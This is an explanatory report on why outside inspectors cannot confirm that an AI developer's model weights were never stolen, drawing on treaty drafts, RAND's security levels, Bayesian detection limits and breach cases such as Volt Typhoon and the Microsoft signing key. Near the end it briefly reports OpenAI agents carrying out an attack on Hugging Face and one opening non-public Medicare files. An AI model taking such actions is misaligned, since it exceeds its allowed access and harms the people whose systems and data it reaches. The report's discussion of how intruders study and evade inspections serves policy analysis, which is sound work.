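# Why undetected breaches and insiders resist outside verification of AI developers' security

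## What would a state be verifying about another state's AI developers?

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would have states check what AI developers in other states are doing, including whether they protect their models from theft. A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, and the owner finds nothing missing because the original stays in place.

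Four parties matter to verification. The developer trains the model and holds the weights. The host state, where the developer works, answers for the developer under the agreement. The verifying state, or a body acting for it, wants to know whether the host state is complying with the agreement. The thief may be a criminal group, a rival company or a third state. It may also be the verifying state, since a government that sends inspectors to a foreign laboratory may have an intelligence service that would like a copy of the weights.

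Thieves can break into a developer's network or premises, or they can work through an insider, a person with legitimate access who uses it against the developer's interests. A compromise is any unauthorised access to a developer's systems, premises or staff, whether or not the intruder takes anything. Some developers publish their models' weights, which leaves nothing to steal, so the problem concerns only models whose weights developers keep private.

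### Why a theft matters to an agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants states to halt the race towards AI far smarter than people. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². States would check compliance mainly by tracking the expensive, specialised AI chips that developers need by the thousand to train a leading model.

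Theft would bypass all of this. The thief gets a trained model without having to train it, so inspectors have no training run to detect. Running a model also typically takes less computing power than training it. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which could hold a trillion weights if they were compressed to one byte each, as is common, but not at two bytes each. A cluster that small could serve only a few users, but that may be enough for the thief.

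Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement focuses on preventing training. They argue that once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by being run, an agreement also has to control whether such models are run, which takes more invasive measures. So the later an agreement comes, the more it depends on knowing where copies of these models are.

The safeguards that developers build into a model also offer little protection after a theft. Developers commonly train models to follow a written specification of how to behave, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of an earlier MIRI study, no defence yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round that specification.

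### What the proposals ask for

The earlier study, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), in effect examines how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement on AI. Its three main policy goals are locating chips, ruling out large training runs and authenticating tests of models. It treats weight security as a means of verifying limits that an agreement might place on how states use their models, such as a ban on using them to make weapons. The verifier has to know of every running copy of a model, which is impossible if one has been stolen, and has to know that each copy runs under the agreed oversight.

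Scher and Thiergart judge that the most promising way to meet it is to gather a model's weights in a few monitored locations and secure them there. In the strictest version, the weights never leave the data centre where they were trained. They rate the feasibility of this as "medium" and put it one to five years away, provided that security is very good and probably also continuously monitored.

The demand is severe because the attackers could include states and the developers themselves. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on subverting verification. They want the mechanisms to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They also want the weights protected against insiders, including the AI developer and the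 country that operates the data centre, whereas ordinary security assumes that the owner wants to keep thieves out.

MIRI's later summary keeps the same condition, stating that monitoring every copy of a model may be doable if states can secure the weights in a few data centres. It also lists security audits among the tasks visiting inspectors could start almost at once. But an audit falls far short of establishing that the weights are secure, and most of the difficulty lies in closing that gap.

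Under the draft treaty's article on training, inspectors from both the United States and China would sit in the training facility and approve each monitored run in writing. They could not take storage devices or data out of the facility. But the coalition's technical body may ask for saved versions of the model during training, and for the finished model, and it must "maintain robust security practices". Verification would therefore create more copies of the model, give more people access and add another target for attackers, so a host state would have good reason to ask who checks the inspectorate's security. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan.

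Governments are a long way from any of this. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within two days both governments had announced a standing dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the announcements from the White House and China's State Council. Although the White House refers to AI as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, both texts commit the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a channel for incidents.

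On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list inspection of developers' security. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

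Bessent said after the talks that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, and also reports Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The incident channel comes closest to addressing weight security, but the published wording leaves open whether a theft of weights would count as an incident. Even if it does, a host state can report only the thefts it has noticed, and it may choose not to report them.

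### Three different claims

If an agreement required states to keep their developers' weights secure, a verifying state could try to confirm any of three claims, which need very different evidence.

A state might want to confirm that a security measure exists. For example, if a developer declares that only twelve employees can read the weights, an inspector can ask for the access list, count the names and watch a demonstration.

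The verifying state might want to confirm that the measure works, meaning that people who are not on the access list cannot get at the weights. Reading the list cannot show this, so someone has to try to get in. A failed attempt is weaker evidence the less skill and money the tester had.

Or it might want to confirm that the weights have never been compromised. This claim covers the whole period since the weights were created, every route into the building and the network, and each of the twelve people on the list. Neither of the other claims implies it. The developer may have introduced the list in March, two months after somebody copied the weights. The list may work perfectly on the main storage system while an intruder reads a forgotten backup. One of the twelve may be working for a foreign service, and the list would still let that person in. Nor does the absence of a compromise imply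 the other claims, since a careless developer may have lost nothing simply because nobody tried to steal the weights.

The claim a verifying state needs to check depends on how the agreement words the duty. If states promised only to maintain certain security measures, inspectors could check compliance fairly well, but a host state could comply fully even as the weights left the country. An agreement that relies on knowing of every copy of a model needs the claim that no compromise has occurred. Once that claim is false, better security cannot make it true again, because nobody can be sure of recalling a copy. Inspectors also have the least to examine when checking this claim.

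### Secure against whom?

Even the more modest claim that a measure works has no definite meaning unless the attacker is specified. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, built its study *Securing AI Model Weights* around this point. The study identified 38 attack methods in nine categories, from simple tricks played on employees to a military takeover of the site. It sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs on a low budget to the best-resourced states, and assessed how feasible each attack would be for each class.

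One of its examples is finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software on which a model runs. An amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of succeeding, while the most capable state would have a more than 80 percent chance. These figures are expert estimates from 2024 rather than counts of real attacks, but the gap is wide enough to matter even if both are fairly inaccurate.

RAND then proposed five security levels. Each is a set of measures designed to stop one class of attacker. The lowest consists of off-the-shelf protections that are effective only against amateurs, and the highest relies on advanced forms of network isolation meant for the most capable states. RAND described some of the measures against such states as not yet feasible. It also named steps that developers could take within a year:

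- keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems;
- letting fewer people have access to them;
- hardening the interfaces through which weights could leak;
- hiring outsiders to attempt break-ins;
- layering defences so that one failure is not fatal;
- running programmes against insider threats;
- using confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while a program is working on it.

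In May 2024 none of these was in wide use, by RAND's account.

Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine an attacker in RAND's highest class who also has physical access to the chips. A verifying state would need evidence that a developer can withstand such an attacker. Even accurate evidence that the developer has reached one of the middle security levels would not show whether it could stop more capable attackers, who are the ones that great powers entering an agreement have most reason to fear.

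RAND's percentages in the example are for one route, and a thief needs only one that works. An attacker with a 20 percent chance on each of ten independent routes would get through on at least one of them about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real routes are not independent, and a defender who notices the first attempt may close the others, so the figure is only an illustration. But it shows that a verifier cannot conclude that the weights are safe because one measure is strong. RAND intended its levels as guidelines and warned against using them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime, which is roughly how a treaty would use them. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, said at its release that security "is never perfect" and that even well-resourced organisations suffer breaches.

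### The robbed host and the leaking host

A verifying state also has to consider whether the host is honest. An honest host whose weights were stolen without its knowledge will sincerely but wrongly declare that no compromise has occurred. It has its own reasons to guard the weights. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not even need an agreement if chip export controls and very strong security around weights preserved its lead. An honest host can open its records and let its staff talk, but its own security team found nothing in those records, and inspectors who reread them may repeat the team's mistake.

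A dishonest host might deliberately pass the weights to an ally, a favoured company or a secret project of its own outside the monitored data centre. It knows about the leak, controls the buildings and records, and can prepare for an inspection. Better intrusion detection is of little use if the people operating the detectors are moving the weights.

A dishonest host has accomplices, since somebody had to order the copy and somebody had to make it. Scher and Thiergart put a good deal of trust in whistleblower programmes, backed by guarantees of asylum, and in interviews with staff on neutral ground. Those methods could expose a deliberate leak, but they would help much less with a host that was robbed, because nobody inside would have anything to report except perhaps an insider who helped the thief.

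| Claim | Honest host | Dishonest host |
|---|---|---|
| A security measure exists | The host shows it, and inspectors can believe what they see | The host shows it at the declared site and may keep a copy elsewhere |
| The measure works | A test tells host and verifier something new | The measure may stop outsiders, but the host holds the keys |
| No compromise has occurred | The host believes so and may be wrong | The host may know otherwise and deny it |

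A state's declaration may be false even when the officials who face the inspectors are honest. A developer could hide a breach from its own government to avoid embarrassment, or a security service could take a copy of a model without telling the ministry that signs the declarations.

The distinction matters most after something has gone wrong, such as a model's weights turning up in a third country. The discovery alone does not show whether the host was robbed or gave the weights away, and a dishonest host will report a robbery. Under the draft treaty, the response to violations starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate. But a host that was robbed needs help finding the intruder, and sanctions would teach it not to report the next theft.

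## Why does finding no breach not prove there was none?

An inspection that finds no breach does not prove that no compromise has occurred, because the inspectors may have missed something. It supports only a no-indication finding, meaning that the checks turned up no sign of a breach. Discovering a single breach, however, is enough to refute the claim that no compromise has occurred.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes an inherent asymmetry in computer security: observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, was writing about whether systems can withstand attack, which depends partly on attacks nobody has tried yet. The claim that no compromise has occurred is simpler in one respect, since it concerns the past and is either true or false. But inspectors face the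 same asymmetry, because they can find evidence that a compromise occurred but cannot show by observation that none did.

If nobody can show that a system is secure, nobody can show that it would still be secure without a particular measure. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley says that "you can't ever show that something is not necessary for security". This could cause trouble under a treaty, because inspectors who wanted another protection or another look around the building could always call it necessary, and the host state could never prove them wrong.

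### How much a clean check is worth

A clean check lowers the probability of a compromise, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifying state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone has compromised a developer, and that its inspectors have a 40 percent chance of finding a compromise if there is one. Among 1,000 such developers, 300 would have a compromise, of which the inspectors would find 120 and miss 180. They would also find nothing at the 700 developers with no compromise. So 880 developers would get a clean result, and 180 of those, about 20 percent, would still have a compromise.

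In general, if p is the probability of a compromise before the check and d is the detection probability, the probability after a clean check is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a compromise exists and inspectors miss it, and the denominator is the chance of a clean result for any reason. This assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they also raised one at 40 percent of the developers with no compromise, a clean result would leave the probability of a compromise unchanged at 30 percent.

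Repeating the check helps a great deal if each check has an independent chance of success. Five checks would all miss a compromise only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), so five clean results would lower the probability of a compromise to about 3 percent. Eight would lower it to below 1 percent. A single check would need a detection probability of about 98 percent to do the same.

### The floor

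This calculation assumes that the inspectors have some chance of finding any compromise. Suppose instead that half of all possible compromises are undetectable by their method, while the detection probability for the other half is still 40 percent. For example, inspectors who search network records may learn nothing about a chip altered before delivery.

| Clean checks | Probability of compromise if all kinds are detectable | Probability if half are undetectable |
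|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 17.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 17.6% |

Five clean checks now leave a probability of compromise of about 19 percent, and more checks cannot bring it below about 18 percent. Of the 1,000 developers, 150 have a compromise that the inspectors will never find, so they always get the same clean results as the 700 with no compromise. Those 150 are about 18 percent of the 850 developers that always pass. If u is the share of possible compromises that the method cannot detect, this lower limit is pu/(1 − p + pu). Even when u is one in ten, the limit is about 4 percent.

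This floor is the central obstacle to verifying that no compromise has occurred. More inspections, more inspectors or longer visits, the natural requests of a verifying state unhappy with a clean result, do not lower the floor if the method stays the same. A different method lowers it only to the extent that it can detect compromises the first could not. A second method that could find half of the previously undetectable compromises would, with enough repetition, bring the floor down to about 10 percent. The chance of at least one compromise also rises when an agreement covers several developers. If each of five developers has an independent 18 percent chance of having been compromised, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one has been.

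Inspectors cannot work out the floor from their own success rate. In the example, a single check finds 20 percent of all compromises, because it finds 40 percent of one half and none of the other. A method with a 20 percent chance of finding each kind of compromise would have the same success rate on a first check. But five clean checks with that method would lower the probability of a compromise to 12 percent, and further clean checks would lower it towards zero.

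The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, ran into this problem. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's flight recorders and heard nothing. When Stone, Keller and colleagues later calculated where the wreck was likely to be, they estimated that the ships had a 77 percent chance of detecting at least one beacon within range (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). To be cautious, they had capped the sensors' performance at 90 percent, because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic, and had allowed a 20 percent chance that a beacon had not survived the crash. For each ship's track that passed within 1,730 metres of a point, they multiplied the chance of having missed a wreck there by 0.23, so two tracks would reduce it to about 5 percent.

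The wreck was in an area the ships had searched. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, it produced no signal, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed. If so, the true detection probability was zero on every pass, and more passes would not have helped.

They doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. Searchers found it in April 2011, after a week of looking. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, Welsh (2014) points out that they would not have found it if they had ruled out the area as already searched.

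### A stolen copy leaves nothing missing

Nuclear inspectors can check for stolen plutonium by weighing the material in a store and comparing the result with the records, since theft reduces the amount left. An inventory of an AI model's weights would not reveal a theft, because the thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place.

The copying itself may leave traces, such as a login record or a burst of outgoing traffic. But inspectors can find a trace only if the intruder left one, it survived until their visit and they recognise it. If the chances of these were 90, 50 and 90 percent, inspectors would detect about 40 percent of breaches. Even inspectors who recognised every surviving trace would detect only 45 percent, because half the traces would be gone before they arrived.

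The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes a theft of this kind. A group linked to China read the email of senior American officials using a stolen copy of a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let the group issue its own passes to other people's mailboxes. The theft was discovered because the group used the key and the State Department, one of the victims, noticed odd activity in its mail records. Microsoft had teams investigate 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months after the discovery it still did not know how or when the theft had happened.

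Microsoft also found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, the part of its network that should have issued the passes. It dated the start of the email intrusion to 15 May 2023. But it normally kept logs for only 30 days, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. It remained unresolved whether the group had taken other keys. An inspector who visited Microsoft in early June 2023 would probably have found the key where it belonged and no evidence of a break-in.

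Stolen weights can be used more discreetly than the signing key, which was useful only for getting into mailboxes, where it left entries in records that a victim could read. A thief can run the weights on private machines, which neither the developer nor its customers can observe. Banerjee notes in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that a developer could easily recognise its own model if the thief published it or offered access to it online. The developer could, for instance, train the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase. But this works only if the developer can type the passphrase into the stolen copy, and a state that stole a model for its intelligence service would have no reason to allow that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that some checks on AI systems would similarly miss large-scale uses that are not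 public, such as disinformation farms and cyber attacks.

### The intruder chooses the method

Unlike the wreckage of Flight 447, intruders try to hide, and they can take the inspection into account when they decide how to get in. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), which sets out mathematical models of inspection, assumes that anyone who breaks the rules does so strategically. One of the models concerns ticket inspectors on public transport in Munich. In theory the fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer had complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the inspectors can check any tickets.

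An intelligence service can study weight inspections in the same way. An agreement would probably list what inspectors may examine, and the host's staff would watch them work. In the worked example, an intruder who picked a method at random would pick an undetectable one half the time, but an intruder who knew which methods the inspectors could not detect would have no reason to use the others. The inspectors would then have no chance of detecting the intrusion, and a clean check would leave the probability of a compromise at 30 percent, however many times they repeated it.

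This is also why past detection rates do not apply to new inspections. Suppose inspectors had found 40 percent of the known intrusions at similar companies over ten years. That figure is probably too high an estimate of what they would find now, because those intruders had not planned around these inspectors and because it leaves out intrusions that nobody, including the inspectors, has ever discovered. Secret inspection methods would help, but a host state that worries about spying is unlikely to admit inspectors whose methods it cannot examine.

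Inspections can deter violations even when their chance of detecting one is modest. In the simplest treaty model that Avenhaus describes, a state keeps to an agreement as long as the detection probability is greater than G/(G + L), where G is the gain from an undetected violation and L is the penalty for a detected one. If the penalty is twice the gain, the threshold is one in three, so the inspectors with a 40 percent chance would deter the state. Deterrence lowers p, the probability that there is anything to find. But it works only on a host that might leak its own weights, and only if the host has no undetectable way to do it. It does little about outside theft, because the penalty would fall on the host and not on the thief.

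### What Cohen's proof does and does not imply

Detection also has a mathematical limit. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. By his definition, a virus is a program that spreads by changing other programs so that they contain a copy of it, which need not be identical to the original.

The proof works by contradiction. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the result implies. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

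The trick requires the virus's author to have access to the detector. In Cohen's practical example, a virus marks infected files with the first line 1234567. A scanner can look for that line, but the virus's author can then change it to 123456. More generally, some virus can evade any given scanner, even though a different scanner could catch that virus. Cohen adds that an attacker who knows how much activity triggers a system's alarm can stay below that level. An intruder who obtained the inspectors' software could likewise test tools against it until one went undetected.

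This theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A real network is finite, so in principle somebody could determine how its programs behave by working through every state its machines can be in. This is infeasible in practice, because even a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2 to the power of 131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

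The theorem also doesn't establish how often a detector must fail. It rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program, but a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could even catch every virus if it also raised false alarms, as in the extreme case Evans mentions of a detector that labels every program a virus.

So Cohen's result means that neither a host state nor an inspectorate can promise that a general-purpose scanner will catch everything. Inspectors may still find the malware on a particular network or rightly conclude that a particular program is harmless. The result gives no value for the detection probability or for the height of the floor. Even a perfect scanner would not settle whether a compromise has occurred, because an intruder can log in with a stolen password and an employee can copy a backup without using any virus.

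A mathematical proof that a program has a particular property covers only what its model includes. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers proved that information could pass through its storage only in ways the security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a way of extracting data through side effects of how a processor works, which violated the property the proof was supposed to guarantee.

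### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

People routinely infer absence from a failed search, and they are often right to. Somebody who looks in the fridge and sees no milk can be fairly sure there is none. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, calls the usual account the Probabilistic View, which holds that a failed search is evidence of absence when the searcher had strong reason to expect to find something. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence goes back at least to 1895, when a geologist attributed it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land as high as some of his opponents believed, it would have left traces all over the country, and there were hardly any.

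The same follows from Bayes' rule. If a check has a 99 percent chance of detecting a compromise, one clean result lowers the probability of a compromise from 30 percent to about 0.4 percent. So the objection is correct whenever the detection probability is high and the inspectors have good reason to believe it is.

Besides listening for beacons, crews searching for Flight 447 swept parts of the seabed with sonar and picked up objects as small as oil drums. This confirmed that the sonar was working and would very probably have shown a field of wreckage. The ships that listened for beacons had no comparable test, because they would have heard nothing whether the sea below was empty or held a dead beacon.

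Inspectors at an AI developer can be in the same position as the sonar crews if they ask a narrow enough question. They can compare every file on a disk with the weights and be nearly certain that no unencrypted copy is there, although they would miss an encrypted one. They can also search a set of machines for a known piece of malware, after planting a harmless sample to confirm that the search works. In both cases, the target has to leave a trace where they search, the records have to be intact, and they can measure how often the method succeeds. An agreement could rely on findings like these. But each finding covers only one disk or one piece of malware, and nobody has a reliable search for some of the other routes to the weights.

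Brewer goes further than the Probabilistic View, arguing that geologists may treat absence as evidence even when they had little hope of finding traces, because doing so gives them a framework for testing their other assumptions, such as whether the traces would have survived. Inspectors could borrow part of this approach by stating which traces they expected and why these should have survived, so that others could check their reasoning. But revising a wrong conclusion later, as a geologist can, would not get the weights back if a government had already acted on it.

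The result also depends on the starting estimate of 30 percent, which some might consider too high. With a prior of 2 percent, five clean checks would leave about a 1 percent probability of compromise, even if half of all compromises were undetectable, and some governments might accept that. But the final figure would be low mainly because the prior was low, since the inspections would only cut it roughly in half. A verifying state would need some other reason to believe that compromises are rare, such as a record of how seldom intruders get into well-defended organisations.

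## How long do intruders go unnoticed, and who finds them?

The closest thing to a record of how long intruders go unnoticed comes from companies that investigate break-ins. Mandiant, part of Google, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and the intruder's discovery. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. In about half the cases, the victim learned of the intruder from someone else.

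| Where the first sign came from | All investigations | Ransomware only |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to announce themselves. If they were the attackers in every case where the attacker told the victim about the breach, ransomware cases made up about 32 percent of the sample, and outsiders alerted about 43 percent of the remaining victims.

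Two weeks is long enough to steal a model. Copying two terabytes of weights in 14 days requires sending out about 13 megabits a second, roughly the traffic of one ultra-high-definition video stream.

### Intrusions that nobody counts

Mandiant counts an intrusion only after somebody notices something and calls the firm in. Suppose an intelligence service breaks into twenty companies. Four discover the intruder, after 100, 120, 124 and 300 days, and the other sixteen never do. Investigators would report a median dwell time of 122 days. If the sixteen undiscovered intrusions all last longer than 300 days, the true median is above 300, but nobody could learn that from statistics based on investigations.

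Mandiant's actual median for espionage cases in 2025 was also 122 days. In that time, a thief could take the two terabytes at about 16 gigabytes a day. But a verifying state has more reason to worry about the intrusions missing from the sample than about the median. To estimate the probability of detection, it would have to divide the number of intrusions found by the number that took place, and Mandiant can count only those that were found.

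The overall median also depends on which victims hire Mandiant. The firm attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans working in remote IT jobs, which also had a median of 122 days. So the median can rise even if no type of intruder has become harder to find. Mandiant's cases also underrepresent intruders who are caught quickly, because a company that catches one within an hour has little reason to pay outside investigators. The 14-day median may therefore overstate how long ordinary criminals go unnoticed and greatly understate how long spies do.

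### Volt Typhoon in American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that the US government says works for the Chinese state and has broken into American power, water, transport and communications networks. China denies involvement. American intelligence agencies and Microsoft detected the group's code in telecommunications systems in Guam and elsewhere in the United States around February 2023, according to New York Times reporting summarised by OODA Loop (2023).

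When Microsoft disclosed the group's activity that May, it said the group had been active since mid-2021, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nine months later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners described signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, since early 2019 or before, in their advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*.

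The group rarely installed malicious software. It logged in with stolen passwords and used the administration tools already on the victim's machines, so its activity resembled ordinary maintenance. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. It copied victims' security logs to study who normally logged in and when, and it deleted selected entries to hide its activity. At one victim, it probably copied the database of user accounts from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current.

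One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Its assistant general manager learned of the breach in November 2023, when the FBI phoned him. Investigators traced the intrusion back to February, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*.

Nobody has established how many victims Volt Typhoon has. Rob Lee, who heads Dragos, the security company that helped Littleton, told reporters that the United States and other NATO countries have compromised sites that "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Lee's company sells help with such intrusions. He was mainly pessimistic about utilities that lack the skill to look for intruders, such as those in the water sector, and said that several of the largest electricity companies can find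 and remove the group.

A leading AI developer is more like those large companies than like Littleton. Volt Typhoon also had an easier task than someone stealing model weights. American agencies believe it wanted to keep its access for sabotage in a future crisis, so it could stay almost silent for long periods. But someone stealing a large model has to move terabytes of data at some point. The five years show how long a patient state can keep access, but a developer might notice the theft itself sooner.

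### Salt Typhoon in the telephone networks

Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials link to the Chinese state, broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies and accessed the calls and texts of senior politicians and officials. Galante (2025) described it to Congress as a multi-year operation. An August 2025 advisory from American and allied agencies dated the activity to at least 2021.

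The telephone companies do not seem to have been the first to find the Salt Typhoon intruders. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that her agency had found the same intruders on federal government networks before it understood that they were part of a larger campaign. Critics think the government took too long to make the connection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* assigns the government part of the blame for not warning the companies sooner.

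The investigation began in late spring 2024, but in December the hackers still had access and officials did not know the full extent of the intrusion, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Officials counted at least eight American victims early that month, and a White House official confirmed a ninth on 27 December, Fortune (2024) reported.

Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, acknowledged that officials would probably never know some details of the campaign's scale, and said that many of the companies had not kept adequate logs, Cybersecurity Dive reported. At one company, the intruders had obtained an administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers. They erased logs of their activity, and the remaining logs were inadequate for working out the size of the breach, according to CyberScoop.

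T-Mobile gave a more encouraging account. It said it had kept intruders out by constantly changing its access credentials and closely watching its routers, although it was unclear whether these intruders were Salt Typhoon, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). This suggests that good monitoring can work, but T-Mobile was describing what its own monitoring found, and eight or nine of its competitors also had monitoring.

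The gaps in the evidence also make the findings easier to dispute. In August 2026, a US House of Representatives report prompted by Salt Typhoon found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had never fully left American networks. The next day, Global Times, a newspaper affiliated with China's Communist Party, dismissed the findings as politicised and technically unsupported, according to ComplexDiscovery. A verifying state that accused another of concealing a breach could expect a similar response. If the intruder had erased the logs, the accusing state would have lost the evidence it needed to reply.

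### The stolen Microsoft key

The State Department noticed the theft of Microsoft's signing key, discussed earlier, because its analysts had written their own detection rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to flag programs that read mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed that log in detail. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

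The Commerce Department did not have the expensive licence. The same group had been in its mail since 6 June, but the department learned of this only when Microsoft told it on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, which recorded only later activity. The British victims lacked the extra logs too, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

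If inspectors had asked both departments on 20 June whether anyone had broken into their email, the State Department would have had to answer yes, and the Commerce Department would honestly have answered no. The same group had used the same stolen key against both. The State Department knew mainly because it had the log and analysts who knew what to do with it.

Microsoft also published an explanation of the theft that its evidence did not support. In September 2023, it wrote that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory saved when the system fails), which the group could have accessed during an intrusion in 2021. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that this was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024.

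Microsoft's "leading hypothesis", still unproven, was that staff errors had let the key leave its secure environment and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account, as quoted in Help Net Security's *A "cascade" of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). The engineer had joined when Microsoft bought another company, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its corporate network from that device.

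### AI developers

Less is publicly known about intrusions at AI developers. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology from an employee discussion forum. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

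If an agreement in force in 2023 had required the United States to declare any compromise at its AI developers, officials could have declared in good faith that they knew of none at OpenAI. They would have had no public report of the breach for more than a year. The conclusion that the hacker got no further than the forum also appears to rest on OpenAI's own investigation. Even a theft limited to the forum could help a rival build a similar model.

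In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, an outside security company, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing users' conversations and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, but Wiz's chief technologist thought others had probably found it too because it was so easy to find.

Developers can also be slow to learn what their own AI systems have done. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents on 20 July. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Neither incident was a theft of weights, but OpenAI was running these agents itself, so it had a better chance of recording their activity than that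 of an intruder trying to hide.

### The limits of logs

To find out whether anyone has copied a developer's weights, inspectors would depend heavily on logs that the developer keeps for its own purposes and usually deletes after a set period. Mandiant describes 90 days as standard. In its cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that intruders install on equipment such as network devices, intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. A victim that kept logs for 90 days would have discovered an intrusion of average length after losing the records of its first 303 days, including any trace of how the intruder got in.

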